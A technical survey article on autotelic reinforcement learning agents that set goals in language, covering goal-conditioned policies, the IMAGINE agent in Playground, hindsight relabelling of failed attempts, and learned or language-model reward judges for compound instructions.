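# Reinforcement learning agents that set and pursue goals stated in language, including instructions that combine several tasks

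## Agents that set themselves goals in words

An autotelic agent is a program that generates its own goals, rewards itself for reaching them and learns from the attempts. The word comes from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end, or goal). *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) proposed it for agents that use reinforcement learning to solve problems they invent themselves. The idea that a learner should invent its own problems comes from developmental robotics, which models how children acquire skills. Otherwise, a builder who wants an agent with a thousand skills has to specify a thousand goals and a test of success for each. Some autotelic agents represent their goals as positions or pictures, and others as sentences. A sentence that states a goal, such as "grow red plant", is called a goal description.

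### One policy for many goals

In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state *s* of its environment and takes an action *a*, and the environment moves to a new state. A reward function *R* turns each such transition into a number. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward in total:

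$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots$$

Here *r*<sub>1</sub> is the reward for the next step, *r*<sub>2</sub> is the reward for the step after it, and so on. The constant γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. A chess program might receive +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the standard setting, an engineer writes a single reward function and the agent learns a single skill.

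Researchers can give one agent many skills by adding the goal to the policy's input. This goal-conditioned policy chooses actions based on both the current situation and the goal, so the agent can behave differently in the same scene when its goal changes. Colas and colleagues trace the idea to work by Kaelbling in 1993. A 2011 system called Horde learned a separate estimate of future reward for each goal, and used experience gathered under one goal to train the estimates for all the others. In 2015 Schaul and colleagues replaced the separate estimates with one neural network that takes the goal as an input, and found that the network transferred what it had learned to new goals.

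The same survey defines a goal as a pair, *g* = (*z<sub>g</sub>*, *R<sub>g</sub>*). Here *z<sub>g</sub>* is a compact code for the goal. For a goal in words, this code is the output of a language encoder, a network that turns the goal description into a list of numbers. *R<sub>g</sub>* is a reward function, which tests whether the agent's behaviour satisfies the description. The agent needs both, because it cannot learn to "grow red plant" from the description without a function that determines which outcomes count as growing a red plant.

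### The autotelic loop

A goal-conditioned policy does not make an agent autotelic, since an experimenter may still pick every goal and hand out every reward. The autotelic agent does both for itself, in a loop:

1. **Choose** a goal.
2. **Act** on it, using the goal-conditioned policy, until the episode ends.
3. **Judge** the behaviour with the reward function.
4. **Relabel** the attempt: store it under a goal it did reach, whatever goal the agent was pursuing.
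5. **Learn**, by updating the policy and, in fuller versions, the reward function and the set of goals.

In the survey's pseudocode, the agent relabels goals before it computes rewards, because the same movement can earn a reward under one goal and none under another.

Colas and colleagues use "autotelic" broadly in their survey. An agent could learn four things about its goals: how to encode them, which ones exist, which to pursue, and how to recognise success. They apply the word to any agent that learns which goals to pursue, even if an engineer supplied the rest. Whether a system qualifies also depends on what one counts as part of the agent. Agent57, a game-playing program, picks at the start of each episode how to weigh the game's score against a bonus for exploring. Its designers did not describe that choice as a goal, but Colas and colleagues consider the program autotelic if the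 agent includes the mechanism that picks the weighting.

### Why sentences suit the purpose

The usual alternative is to state a goal as a target state, which specifies the objects, their coordinates and their appearance. An agent in a scene with three red cats cannot reach a target state that specifies the positions of dogs and lions. A goal stated in language can leave irrelevant details open and so cover many situations. For example, "Grow any plant" applies to every scene with a plant in it and requires only that at least one plant gets bigger.

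Words from learned goals can also be recombined to describe new ones. *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of agents that have learned to grasp blue objects and to put green objects on a table, and can then grasp green objects without further training. This is systematic generalisation, which means understanding a new combination of words after learning each word in other combinations. It gives the agent a good first guess, but the guess can be wrong because similarly worded goals may require different actions. For example, feeding a cat and feeding a plant both involve bringing something, but cat food is not suitable for the plant.

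*Instructed* agents use language without setting their own goals. They receive a sentence from outside and learn to carry it out. One example is the learner in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026), which plays the survival game Craftax. A single goal-conditioned policy receives the text of a selected goal through a fixed language encoder, and earns a reward of 1 on the step where that goal succeeds and 0 otherwise. The goals and their success conditions come from a ready-made list. An autotelic agent may contain an identical policy, but it picks its own goals and decides for itself whether it has fulfilled them.

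*Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021) relates this contrast to three ways children learn. Direct instruction corresponds to the agent that follows commands, and free play to the agent that pursues its own goals alone. In guided play, an adult steers the child's exploration without dictating it. Education researchers think guided play works best, but the paper found only preliminary attempts at it in artificial agents, including IMAGINE.

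### IMAGINE and the Playground world

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, built IMAGINE and a small world called Playground to test it in. Playground is a flat square, and the agent is a disc with a gripper. Every scene holds three objects drawn from 32 types: ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture, and two supplies, water and food. Objects are red, blue or green, in varying shades and sizes. The agent can move, grasp things, and make animals grow by bringing them food or water, but plants grow only with water.

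A small grammar with three verbs generates the descriptions of the 256 achievable goals:

- *go* and a zone, as in "go bottom left";
- *grasp* and an object, as in "grasp red cat" or "grasp any blue thing";
- *grow* and a living thing, as in "grow green animal".

Words such as "animal" and "plant" name categories that appear nowhere in what the agent perceives. It perceives a cactus and a rose as two different types, and only language groups them as plants.

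The agent shares this world with a social partner, a hard-coded program that stands in for a parent. The partner arranges the scene to suit the goal the agent has chosen, and at the end of the episode it describes what the agent has done, but it never gives orders or rewards.

In an episode partway through training, the agent might draw "grow red cat" from the goals it knows. The partner then places a red cat in the scene, adds a supply such as food because the goal begins with "grow", and fills the third place at random, perhaps with a green chair. The language encoder turns the sentence into 100 numbers. At every step, the policy takes the scene and those numbers as input and outputs three numbers, two for movement and one for the gripper.

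To achieve the goal "grow red cat", the agent must carry the food to the cat. If it grabs the cat instead and is still holding it at the end, the partner returns every description it knows that fits the final state, including "you grasp red cat" and "you grasp any red thing". The agent removes "you" from each description to turn it into a goal, and adds any new goals to its list. The final state becomes an example of success for each of these goals and an example of failure for every other goal on the list, including "grow red cat". These examples train the reward function. The agent also stores its movements in a memory, from which it later draws batches, relabels them and updates the policy. An episode in which the agent failed to grow a cat therefore still helps it learn to grasp one.

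At first the agent knows no goals, so it feeds the policy random numbers in place of an encoded sentence and acts more or less aimlessly until the partner has something to describe. Later it can also pursue imagined goals, which are descriptions it composes itself and has never been told it achieved.

IMAGINE relies heavily on its partner. By default, the partner gives accurate and complete descriptions, is always present, and ensures that the scene contains the objects a goal requires. The agent also receives a list of object features instead of an image. IMAGINE chooses its goals and computes its own rewards, but the partner's vocabulary determines which outcomes have names. Colas and colleagues made these simplifications deliberately, to study goals separately from the problems of vision and full natural language.

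### Combining words and combining tasks

Each of IMAGINE's goals combines words, such as a verb, a colour and an object, to describe a single task. A compound instruction combines several tasks, and it can do so in five ways. The examples below use Playground's vocabulary, but IMAGINE's grammar does not include any of them.

| Kind | Example | Condition for success |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | "grasp red cat, then go top left" | both, in that order |
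| Repetition | "grasp blue chair twice" | the same outcome, the stated number of times |
| Conjunction | "grow red cat and grow green tree" | both, in any order |
| Disjunction | "grasp blue door or grasp red lamp" | at least one of the two |
| Negation | "do not grasp any dog" | the outcome never occurs |

It can be hard to distinguish an instruction that combines words within one task from one that combines several tasks. "Grow any plant" can be satisfied by growing a cactus or a rose, but it is still one task with one verb. The distinction matters because success with one kind of combination is weak evidence of success with the other. For example, an agent that learns "grasp" and "green tree" separately and then understands "grasp green tree" may still fail at "grasp green tree, then go left".

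Whole tasks are harder to combine, and *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) illustrates why with a rat that has learned two goals. One is to reach a big cheese and a small blue cheese, and the other is to reach the same big cheese and a small pink one. Each goal has its own best path. If the rat averages the two paths, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. To achieve the combined goal of collecting all three, it needs a new path that resembles neither. Combining two goals and then planning therefore gives a different result from planning for each goal and then combining the behaviours.

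Instructions containing "then" or "twice" also make success harder to judge. IMAGINE's reward function uses the state of the scene and how it has changed since the episode began. This is enough for "grow red cat", because the cat is now bigger, but the final scene may not show the order of two events, or that a chair was picked up and put down again. Abel and Ho restate a more general result of this kind. For some ways of dividing all possible policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, no reward that depends only on the latest state will rank every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one.

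### From children's speech to language models

Developmental roboticists built machines that set their own goals well before such machines used language. The early systems stored pairs of behaviours and outcomes. They learned locomotion and tool use on real robots, but they generalised poorly and could not easily handle images. Neural networks eased both problems, but the goals remained concrete, mostly target states similar to ones the agent had already seen.

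The argument for using language came from psychology. In the 1920s Jean Piaget noticed that young children narrate their own activities aloud. Lev Vygotsky argued that adults first describe, encourage and suggest, and that children then take over this speech and direct it at themselves, more so when a task is hard. The speech eventually becomes silent inner speech, on his account. IMAGINE follows the same outline, with the partner's descriptions in the role of the adult's commentary and the agent's goal descriptions in the role of the child's private speech. This parallel motivated the design, but the experiments test the agent and provide no evidence about children.

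*Language Grounding through Social Interactions and Curiosity-Driven Multi-Goal Learning* (Lair, Colas and colleagues, 2019) tested LE2, IMAGINE's direct predecessor, on a simulated robot arm with tools and objects. A social partner could describe 51 outcomes, and the agent turned the descriptions it heard into goals. It learned the easier half as fast as an otherwise identical agent with access to the true reward function, then fell behind, but eventually mastered almost all of them. LE2 encoded a sentence by averaging pretrained vectors for its words, and it could pursue only goals that it had already reached once by accident. IMAGINE trained its own language encoder and also pursued goals that it invented.

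Language models now do much of what the hard-coded partner did. LMA3, the agent in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (2023), learned skills in a text-based cooking game with no predefined goals or reward functions. Its language model kept combining subgoals the agent had mastered into more complex goals, so it combined tasks rather than words. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), the agent is a language model that writes whole tasks for itself, but only within the limits of its prompt.

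In *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025), one Gemini model proposes tasks in words, an agent built on Gemini attempts them in a video game, and another Gemini model scores the recording from 0 to 100. The team first tested the training on a fixed list of tasks in ASKA, a game the agent had never seen. The agent earned passing scores on fewer than a quarter of the tasks at the start and on all of them by the end. These scores may overstate its ability, because they came from the same kind of model that had supplied the training signal. A separate check is more convincing because it used human instructions. After training on tasks that Gemini proposed, the agent followed these instructions much further through the game than before, as far as building a shelter within an hour. Whether SIMA 2 sets its own goals depends, as with Agent57, on whether the model that proposes the tasks counts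 as part of the agent.

Judging success remains difficult when a language model takes over the partner's job. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system in which a language model writes success checks as code. These checks cannot distinguish tasks that are impossible in the environment from tasks the agent has not yet learned. IMAGINE has the same problem on a small scale whenever it sets itself the goal "grow red lamp", which is impossible in its environment.

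## Turning descriptions of past behaviour into goals

Autotelic agents depend heavily on relabelling, which treats a failed attempt at one goal as a success at another. Early in training, they fail at most of the goals they set themselves, and many of their later goals come from descriptions of what they did instead.

### From a missed target to a reached one

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its standard form, for goals stated as target states. Its example is a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net. A standard algorithm learns only that the shot failed. But the same movements would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the player can remember them as a way to hit that spot.

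After each episode, the algorithm stores each step twice, once with the original goal and its reward, and once with a goal that the episode reached and the reward recomputed for that goal. The second copy is valid because the goal affects what the agent does but not how the environment responds. The learning algorithm must be *off-policy*, which means it can learn from actions chosen for a different goal or by an older version of the policy.

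Andrychowicz and colleagues demonstrated the benefit of relabelling on a row of bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent gets a reward of −1 at every step until the row matches a random target. A row of 40 bits has about a trillion possible states, so an agent that explores at random almost never reaches the target. A standard algorithm solved the task only up to 13 bits without relabelling, but solved it with 50 bits when relabelling was added.

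The method needs a way to name a goal that any given state satisfies. If *f<sub>g</sub>*(*s*) equals 1 when state *s* satisfies goal *g* and 0 otherwise, the builder must supply a function *m* such that

$$f_{m(s)}(s) = 1 \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

For a robot arm that pushes a box, *m*(*s*) is just the position of the box. When goals are sentences, computing *m*(*s*) requires a way to describe the state in words.

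In *ACTRCE* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2019), a teacher describes what the agent achieved. For example, an agent in a room from the video game Doom might be given the goal "Go to the armor" but end up at a blue torch. The teacher then supplies the description "Go to blue torch", and the agent stores the episode under that goal with a reward of 1. A second teacher names a goal that the agent did not reach, because Chan and colleagues found that the agent also needed examples of failure. They also trained agents with an arbitrary code for each instruction instead of a sentence. These agents learned single tasks as quickly as agents given sentences, but did worse on tasks that joined two destinations with "and", succeeding on only 24% of them.

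### One attempt in the memory

Gaven, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *SAC-GLAM*, used a text version of Playground with compound instructions. One of their scenes contains green water, a green mouse, a blue rose, a red rose, a blue lion and red food, and the goal is "grow green mouse then grow blue rose". Suppose the agent feeds the mouse but runs out of time before it waters the rose. The memory could then hold the attempt under three goals:

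| Step | Action | Reward for "grow green mouse then grow blue rose" | Reward for "grasp red food" | Reward for "grow green mouse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to red food | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | grasp | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | go to green mouse | 0 | – | 0 |
| 4 | release the food; the mouse grows | 0 | – | 1 |

Under the original goal, the agent learns nothing about which actions were useful. Under "grow green mouse", the reward at step 4 also gives credit to the earlier steps. With γ = 0.99, the value used in the experiment, walking to the food at step 1 has a return of 0.99³, or about 0.97. Under "grasp red food", the stored attempt ends at step 2, where the agent reached that goal.

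The agent in this experiment is a small language model, Flan-T5. It reads the scene and the goal as text, and the higher the probability it gives to an action's wording, the more often it takes that action. Gaven and colleagues gave it 400,000 steps and 8,470 possible tasks. It needed fewer steps to learn with relabelling than without it, and fewer than a similar agent trained with PPO, a common algorithm that learns only from fresh attempts and so cannot use relabelled ones.

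IMAGINE relabels attempts only when it draws them from memory, using its learned reward function to check which goals each attempt met. An old attempt can therefore count as a success for a goal the agent learned of much later.

### Who describes the attempt

Most experiments use a program as the social partner. It reads the exact state of the simulation, so its descriptions are accurate and take almost no effort to produce. However, someone has to write the program, and it can describe only the outcomes its author thought of.

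A person could describe anything. Colas and colleagues argue that people find it easier to describe what has just happened than to write a reward function. However, a full run of IMAGINE takes roughly 96,000 episodes, so a person who spent one minute on each would need 1,600 hours. None of the experiments in this section used a live human partner.

An agent can also learn to write the descriptions itself. *HIGhER* (Cideron and Seurin, 2019) trained an agent to produce an instruction from a state, using its own past successes as examples. When the agent later failed at an instruction, it wrote a new one that matched what it had done and stored the episode as a success. The agent no longer needs an outside partner, but it must first succeed often enough by other means to collect the examples.

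LMA3 uses a language model to describe what the agent achieved. The agent acts in CookingWorld, a text-based kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. An episode lasts 25 steps, and at each step the agent picks one of about 30 to 50 currently possible actions, such as slicing a potato or opening the fridge. After the episode, ChatGPT reads the whole record of actions and observations and lists up to ten goals that the agent achieved, each with its completion step. A second call to the model checks the list, although this check also makes mistakes. For each goal that passes, the agent stores the actions from the start of the episode up to the completion step.

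The time stamps matter most for compound goals. In one sample record from the prompt, the player slices an orange bell pepper at step 52 and roasts it at step 55. "Slice a bell pepper" is complete at step 52, but "slice and cook an orange ingredient" is not complete until step 55. If a stamp is too early, the stored sequence leaves out the action that completed the goal. One of the prompt's examples has this error, dating the cutting of a potato to step 84 when the player cut it at step 85.

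The sample descriptions in the prompt strongly affected which goals the agent discovered. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* compared a prompt containing eleven simple descriptions, such as "roast a white onion", with one that used the same sample records but eleven elaborate descriptions, such as "use the oven for the second time", "open three containers" and "cook an onion first then cut a bell pepper". With the elaborate examples, a significantly larger share of the discovered goals contained "and", "two", "three" or "several times", while category words such as "fruit" or "container" became slightly more common. The total variety of goals also rose and stayed higher, and LMA3 ended with around 9,000 different goal descriptions after 10,000 episodes.

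This result shows which goals the agent found, but gives little evidence about whether it understood them. CookingWorld begins every episode in the same state, and for each goal LMA3 stores the shortest action sequence that has worked and repeats it. An agent that can "open three containers" this way has memorised which three to open without learning to count.

The language model also overlooked some goals that the agent had achieved. The researchers had a list of 69 kitchen goals that they did not show to the agent. After training, they searched its stored action sequences with an exact, hand-written relabeller and found sequences that achieved about 98% of the goals on the list. The agent's success rate had been lower before this search because the model had sometimes described other parts of the same episodes. Cost was another limit in 2023. The experiments took 550,000 calls to ChatGPT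 and cost about $4,400, and the researchers estimated that a single run of a million episodes would cost about $22,400.

### How much to describe

Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) found in *A Song of Ice and Fire* that a partner can ruin learning by describing everything the agent achieved, as IMAGINE's partner does by default. They placed an agent in the kitchen of ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of household science in which water freezes and boils. The agent chooses among about 800 valid actions at each step, and more once it has created new objects.

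A goal in this experiment is any phrase that could appear in the description of the room. The agent reaches the goal "a substance called water" when those exact words appear. The partner cared about 14 goals, which ranged from opening the freezer to making ice and steam. The hard ones all require the agent to obtain water first. An agent that acted at random for 800,000 steps produced an open, empty freezer 4,975 times and a running sink with water in it 68 times, but never reached any of the hard goals.

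Teodorescu and colleagues then trained agents for 800,000 steps in episodes of 30 steps, with ten runs of each version that differed only in their random seeds. The scores below are averages for the partner's 14 goals:

| Version | All goals | Hard goals |
|---|---|---|
| Selective feedback: the partner names only its 14 goals | 71.9 | 50.5 |
| No feedback | 4.2 | 0 |
| Exhaustive feedback: the partner names everything achieved | 0 | 0 |

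Without feedback, the agent learned only when it happened to reach the goal it was pursuing, which was rare. This version also lacked the special memory described below, so the missing feedback may not explain the whole gap.

Exhaustive feedback failed for the opposite reason. Almost every action changes some description, and objects can sit inside containers inside other containers, so the agent collected around 50,000 goals. It chose goals from its memory at random, so even if all 14 of the partner's goals had been there, it would have practised one of those 14 only about once in every 3,600 draws. The researchers stopped this version at 400,000 steps, half the usual training, and it had scored nothing by then.

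The comparison favours selective feedback because the partner named exactly the 14 goals that the test measured, while the exhaustive agent got no credit for anything else it may have learned. The result therefore shows that a partner can steer an agent towards outcomes someone cares about, and that the agent will not find those outcomes by itself in a large enough space of descriptions. This does not conflict with IMAGINE's success under exhaustive feedback, since Playground has only 256 achievable goals.

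### How often to describe

The IMAGINE experiments also tested partners who were often absent. Colas and colleagues measured success on held-out instructions, which the partner never used in its descriptions. They compared each result with that of an agent that had a partner in every episode but could not imagine its own goals.

In one test, the partner was present in a random 10% of episodes. An agent that could imagine goals did about as well as the comparison agent while receiving a tenth of the feedback. In another test, the partner was present only for the first 10% of training, and the agent that could imagine goals did significantly better than the comparison agent. This is probably because early descriptions quickly give the agent a reward function good enough to relabel its own attempts for the rest of training.

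Colas and colleagues also tried a partner that gave only one correct description and one example of an unachieved goal per episode. The agent again matched the comparison agent, even when the partner did this in only half of the episodes. Each test used five runs. The agents with less feedback also had the advantage of imagined goals, so the tests do not isolate the effect of feedback. They do suggest that training could require considerably less human work than the 1,600 hours estimated above. The same calculation gives 160 hours for a partner present only for the first tenth of training.

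### Which attempts to replay

As the agent improves, its memory fills with examples of easy goals. Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) warned in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, an essay published before the ScienceWorld experiments, that an agent might achieve a complex goal only once. If it then draws steps from memory at random, it will hardly ever learn from that success.

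The ScienceWorld agent therefore draws from its memory in three stages:

1. It picks a goal, with equal probability for every goal it has discovered.
2. It picks an attempt, with a 50% chance that the attempt reached that goal.
3. If the attempt was a success, it picks a step, with a 50% chance that the step earned the reward.

About a quarter of the steps it learns from therefore carry a reward, even when the goal is rare. The random agent reached only four goals, 9,634 times in total, and 68 of these were for the sink with water. Drawing by goal would select that goal 25% of the time, compared with 0.7% for drawing in proportion to those counts.

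Teodorescu and colleagues compared this method with one that picks goals in proportion to the number of steps stored for each. With that alternative, the average score fell from 71.9 to 50.3, a large drop compared with the variation between runs. The score on hard goals fell from 50.5 to 17.2, but this drop is less certain because runs varied so widely. Other ways of weighting goals in the first stage, such as favouring those the agent reached about half the time, made almost no difference.

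Gaven and colleagues saw a similar imbalance in their version of Playground. Two-step sequences made up 98% of the tasks, yet relabelled simple goals dominated the memory. The team tried drawing goals in the same proportions as the task list and, separately, filling half of each batch with relabelled steps. Neither change significantly affected how fast the agent learned. This may be because the simple goals in that world are steps towards the compound ones, so practising "grow green mouse" also helps with "grow green mouse then grow blue rose". In ScienceWorld, by contrast, opening the freezer repeatedly does not help the agent to find water.

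### Writing new instructions for the failures of language model agents

Since 2024, researchers have applied relabelling to language models that browse the web or use software tools. People usually supply the tasks, so most of these agents are not autotelic, but their failed attempts also contain information that relabelling can use. *NNetNav* (2024) relied least on human instructions. Its agent first explores a website without any instruction, and a language model then writes one that fits what the agent did. This instruction is feasible because the agent has already carried it out, while one written in advance may not be.

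*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) relabelled failed attempts on a large scale. In one example, an agent searches seven suppliers for a product below a certain price and finds that the best offer is slightly too expensive. The attempt fails, but its results would fully answer a request to compare the seven prices.

Ding collected 3,000 failed and 500 successful attempts by GPT-3.5 on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated shopping, discussion and other websites. The attempts came from 612 of the tasks, and he kept the other 200 for testing. Each failure then went through four stages:

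1. A classifier identifies the type of failure and discards attempts with serious reasoning errors or no useful results.
2. An extractor lists what the attempt actually achieved, using only facts from the web pages and tool outputs.
3. One language model writes a new instruction that fits the list, and a different model checks it. The writer can try up to three times.
4. A program converts each accepted pair into training data, which includes a comparison that teaches the model to prefer the new instruction over the old one for that attempt.

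The pipeline accepted 2,144 of the 3,000 failures and cost $2.98. Three human annotators checked a sample of the accepted pairs and judged 97.1% valid. They also judged 38.7% of the rejected pairs valid, so the filter discarded some good data.

Ding trained several models on the results. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the success rates on the 200 held-out tasks were as follows:

| Training data | Success rate |
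|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| Failures with their original instructions | 13.9% |
| Successes only | 17.8% |
| Relabelling with random instructions | 20.4% |
| Relabelling without the confidence filter | 22.3% |
| Full method | 26.5% |

The small model gained 8.7 percentage points over training on successes alone, and three other models gained between 7.6 and 8.4 points. Random instructions produced 2.6 points of the small model's gain. Accurate descriptions cannot explain that part, which may come from more practice with web pages. The remaining 6.1 points are better evidence that relabelling itself helps.

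The most useful failures were incomplete attempts and those that broke one condition of the task. Attempts that ended in a tool error helped least, since they contained few results to describe. This suggests that relabelling helps less as agents improve, and a further experiment supports this. Ding used the trained model to collect new failures, relabelled them and trained again. The success rate rose to 27.9% and then only to 28.2%, while the share of failures that the pipeline could relabel fell from 71.5% to 66.0%. The models in the study date from 2024, so the gains could be smaller for the much stronger agents of late 2026.

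ECHO, the method of Hu, Van Durme and colleagues (2025) in *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting*, rewrites the attempt as well as the instruction. In a grid world of several rooms, an agent failed to pick up a grey key but passed a grey star on the way. The language model wrote a short plan for picking up the star, which the agent could use if a later task required it. ECHO's average reward was 80% higher than that of a standard language model agent. Rewritten plans risk including actions that the agent never tried. When Hu and colleagues tested 40 such plans, the agent reached the goal with 34 of them, and only two of the six failures came from impossible steps. In a second test, where the agent gathered information from simulated colleagues, ECHO reduced the number of messages but was less accurate than a simpler method that only reflected on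 past attempts.

*Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) instead has the agent carry out the new task again after relabelling. A language model then writes advice based on the attempts, drawing warnings from the failures and instructions from the successes. Relabelling raised the share of successes among these attempts from half to about two thirds. Agents that used the advice succeeded more often on every benchmark in the study.

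*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses hindsight replay for its original purpose, which is to help an agent learn a task it cannot yet do. The method relabels a robot's failed attempts at one task during training and uses the skills they contain to make progress on that task. Most earlier work on robots used new descriptions to enlarge a fixed dataset, so that the robot could follow a wider range of instructions.

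## Judging whether a goal stated in words has been reached

An agent can relabel an attempt only if it can tell which goals the attempt satisfied. An engineer can write a test for each goal in advance when the list of goals is fixed, but an agent that makes up its own goals will eventually pursue one that has no test. For example, IMAGINE can put together "grow green tree" from words it knows, although its partner never describes a plant growing. The agent can attempt this goal immediately, but it cannot learn from the attempt without a reward function that recognises a green tree growing.

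Researchers have tried four kinds of reward function for such sentences:

| Kind | How it decides | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching | Compares the goal with a description of the scene | Something has to describe the scene in words | Misses whatever the description leaves out |
| Learned classifier | Applies a network that has learned from labelled attempts | Thousands of labelled attempts | Guesses badly about unfamiliar words |
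| Model as judge | Asks a language model, or a vision-language model that also takes images | A model call for each attempt | Accepts some failures as successes |
| Code | Runs a program that checks the simulator's variables | Access to those variables | Repeats the same mistake on every attempt |

### Matching the goal with a description

The simplest reward function checks whether the goal's words appear in a description of the scene, as in the ScienceWorld agent of Teodorescu and colleagues. This takes almost no compute, but it works only for goals in the simulator's own wording. An agent pursuing "some water" would never earn a reward if the simulator always prints "a substance called water".

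A looser version turns both texts into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are, which allows for synonyms. The result still depends on the description. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* notes that ELLM, an agent that compares its goals with sentences from a captioning program, can only pursue goals that the captioner can describe and that show in a single state.

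When the agent sees images, a captioning model has to put them into words before they can be compared with the goal, and this adds errors. In *Reward-Zero*, Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026) took images from six successful recordings of simulated robots, at four stages of each task, and checked whether the similarity to the goal rose from each stage to the next. With captions, it rose in 12 of the 18 comparisons, while a random score would rise in about nine. The captions often described progress that had not happened, such as a peg that was "partially inserted" when it was lying on the table. When the researchers phrased a goal as a command, such as "Open the drawer by pulling the handle", the captions repeated its wording before the robot had done anything. When a stricter prompt asked only for visibly completed actions and offered "No actions completed" as a fallback, the model gave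 that answer for every image.

CLIP, a network that turns images and sentences into comparable lists of numbers, can compare an image with the goal directly. Its score rose in 13 of the 18 comparisons, one more than with the slower method, which is too small a difference to show that CLIP is more accurate. It was much faster, taking about 5 milliseconds per image instead of 2 seconds. CLIP had trouble with small objects such as the peg, which was only about seven pixels wide in the image it received.

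### IMAGINE's learned reward function

IMAGINE learns its reward function from the partner's descriptions. The function takes the state of the scene and a goal, and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. It works in three steps:

1. **Encode the goal.** A small network turns the language encoder's output into a mask, α<sup>g</sup>, which is a list of numbers between 0 and 1.
2. **Score each object.** For each object *i*, a list *s<sub>i</sub>* holds the agent's position and gripper state, the object's features, and how all of these have changed since the episode began. The mask multiplies this list entry by entry, which blocks out details that do not matter for the goal. A network then turns the result into a score *r<sub>i</sub>* between 0 and 1. The same network scores every object.
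3. **Combine the scores.** A logical OR returns 1 if at least one object scores above 0.5.

As a formula, with three objects in the scene:

$$R(s, g) = \mathrm{OR}(r_1, r_2, r_3), \qquad r_i = \mathrm{NN}(s_i \odot \alpha^g)$$

Here NN is the shared network and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Suppose the goal is "grow red cat" and the scene contains a red cat that has grown, a green chair and some food. The scores might be 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, so the function returns 1.

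The learned masks are partly interpretable. For "grow" goals, the mask lets through the change in an object's size. For goals about dogs, it blocks the entry for "dog" and lets the other types through, so any remaining signal means the object is not a dog.

The shared network applies what it has learned about an object wherever that object appears in the agent's input. Colas and colleagues compared it with a flat network that reads the whole scene at once, using 50,000 attempts by a trained agent. They measured the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of reported successes that are real with the share of real successes that the function finds.

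| Reward function | Goals in training | Held-out goals |
|---|---|---|
| Shared network for each object | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Flat network | 0.60 | 0.22 |

The flat network performed too poorly, even on its training goals, to be useful to an agent. The shared network's score on held-out goals varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.22. The OR in the function suits "grow any animal", which needs only one object to pass, but it cannot require two different objects to pass.

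The partner's descriptions supply the examples of success, and every known goal they leave out counts as a failure. These failures are reliable only because the partner, by default, mentions every known goal that was reached. If it didn't mention a red cat in the gripper, the function would learn that holding a red cat does not count as "grasp red cat". Failures far outnumber successes because one final state satisfies only a few of the known goals, so Colas and colleagues made successes 20% of the examples for each goal in every training batch. The agent updates the function every 1,200 episodes.

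### Recognising a goal before practising it

An imagined goal has no training examples of success or failure, because the partner never describes it and the agent only collects failures for goals that the partner has described at least once. When the agent practises "grow green tree", its only feedback therefore comes from a reward function trained on other sentences. If the function rejects every attempt, the agent has nothing to learn from, and if it accepts the wrong outcome, the agent learns to produce that outcome.

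The reward function can succeed because recognising an outcome often takes less knowledge than producing it. In IMAGINE, the function learns from a partner's descriptions of animals growing that "grow" means an object got bigger. This meaning also holds for plants, even though food makes only animals grow. An agent that brings food to a tree gets no reward because the tree stays the same size, and it can use the lack of reward to correct its behaviour.

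Colas and colleagues tested the reward function on five kinds of held-out goal. It generalised well to four of them, but not to goals containing the word "flower", which the partner never used. The function could handle new combinations of familiar words, but it had no information about what an unfamiliar word meant.

Errors on imagined goals also tend to last longer. If the function wrongly accepts some final state as "grasp blue chair", a goal the partner has described, the agent will learn to produce that state. The partner will not mention a blue chair, so the state will become an example of failure, which helps correct the mistake. Mistakes about imagined goals get no comparable correction.

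### A language model as judge

LMA3, the agent in the text-based kitchen, uses ChatGPT both to describe attempts and to judge them. ChatGPT reads the record of the episode and answers yes or no for each goal on a list. The prompt includes worked examples, some with nonsensical goals such as "achieved goal: do xx", for which the right answer is no. This method needs no additional training and can handle goals with words such as "several" and "tidy up".

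To check LMA3's judge, humans labeled 100 attempts, 56 as successes and 44 as failures. The judge wrongly accepted 9% of the failures and wrongly rejected 9% of the successes.

These rates seem low, but they can be a serious problem for rare goals. Suppose that only 5% of attempts at some goal succeed. The share of reported successes that are real is then

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.91}{0.05 \times 0.91 + 0.95 \times 0.09} = \frac{0.0455}{0.131} \approx 0.35$$

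If 50 of 1,000 attempts succeeded, the judge would accept about 46 of them, along with about 86 of the 950 failures. About 35% of the accepted attempts would be real successes, compared with 93% in the human-labelled sample, where more than half of the attempts had succeeded.

This illustrative calculation assumes that the error rates carry over to rare goals. The rates are also uncertain. A 9% false positive rate among 44 failures means about four mistakes, which is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 21%. As the rate rises across that range, the share of apparent successes that are real in the example falls from about 55% to 19%.

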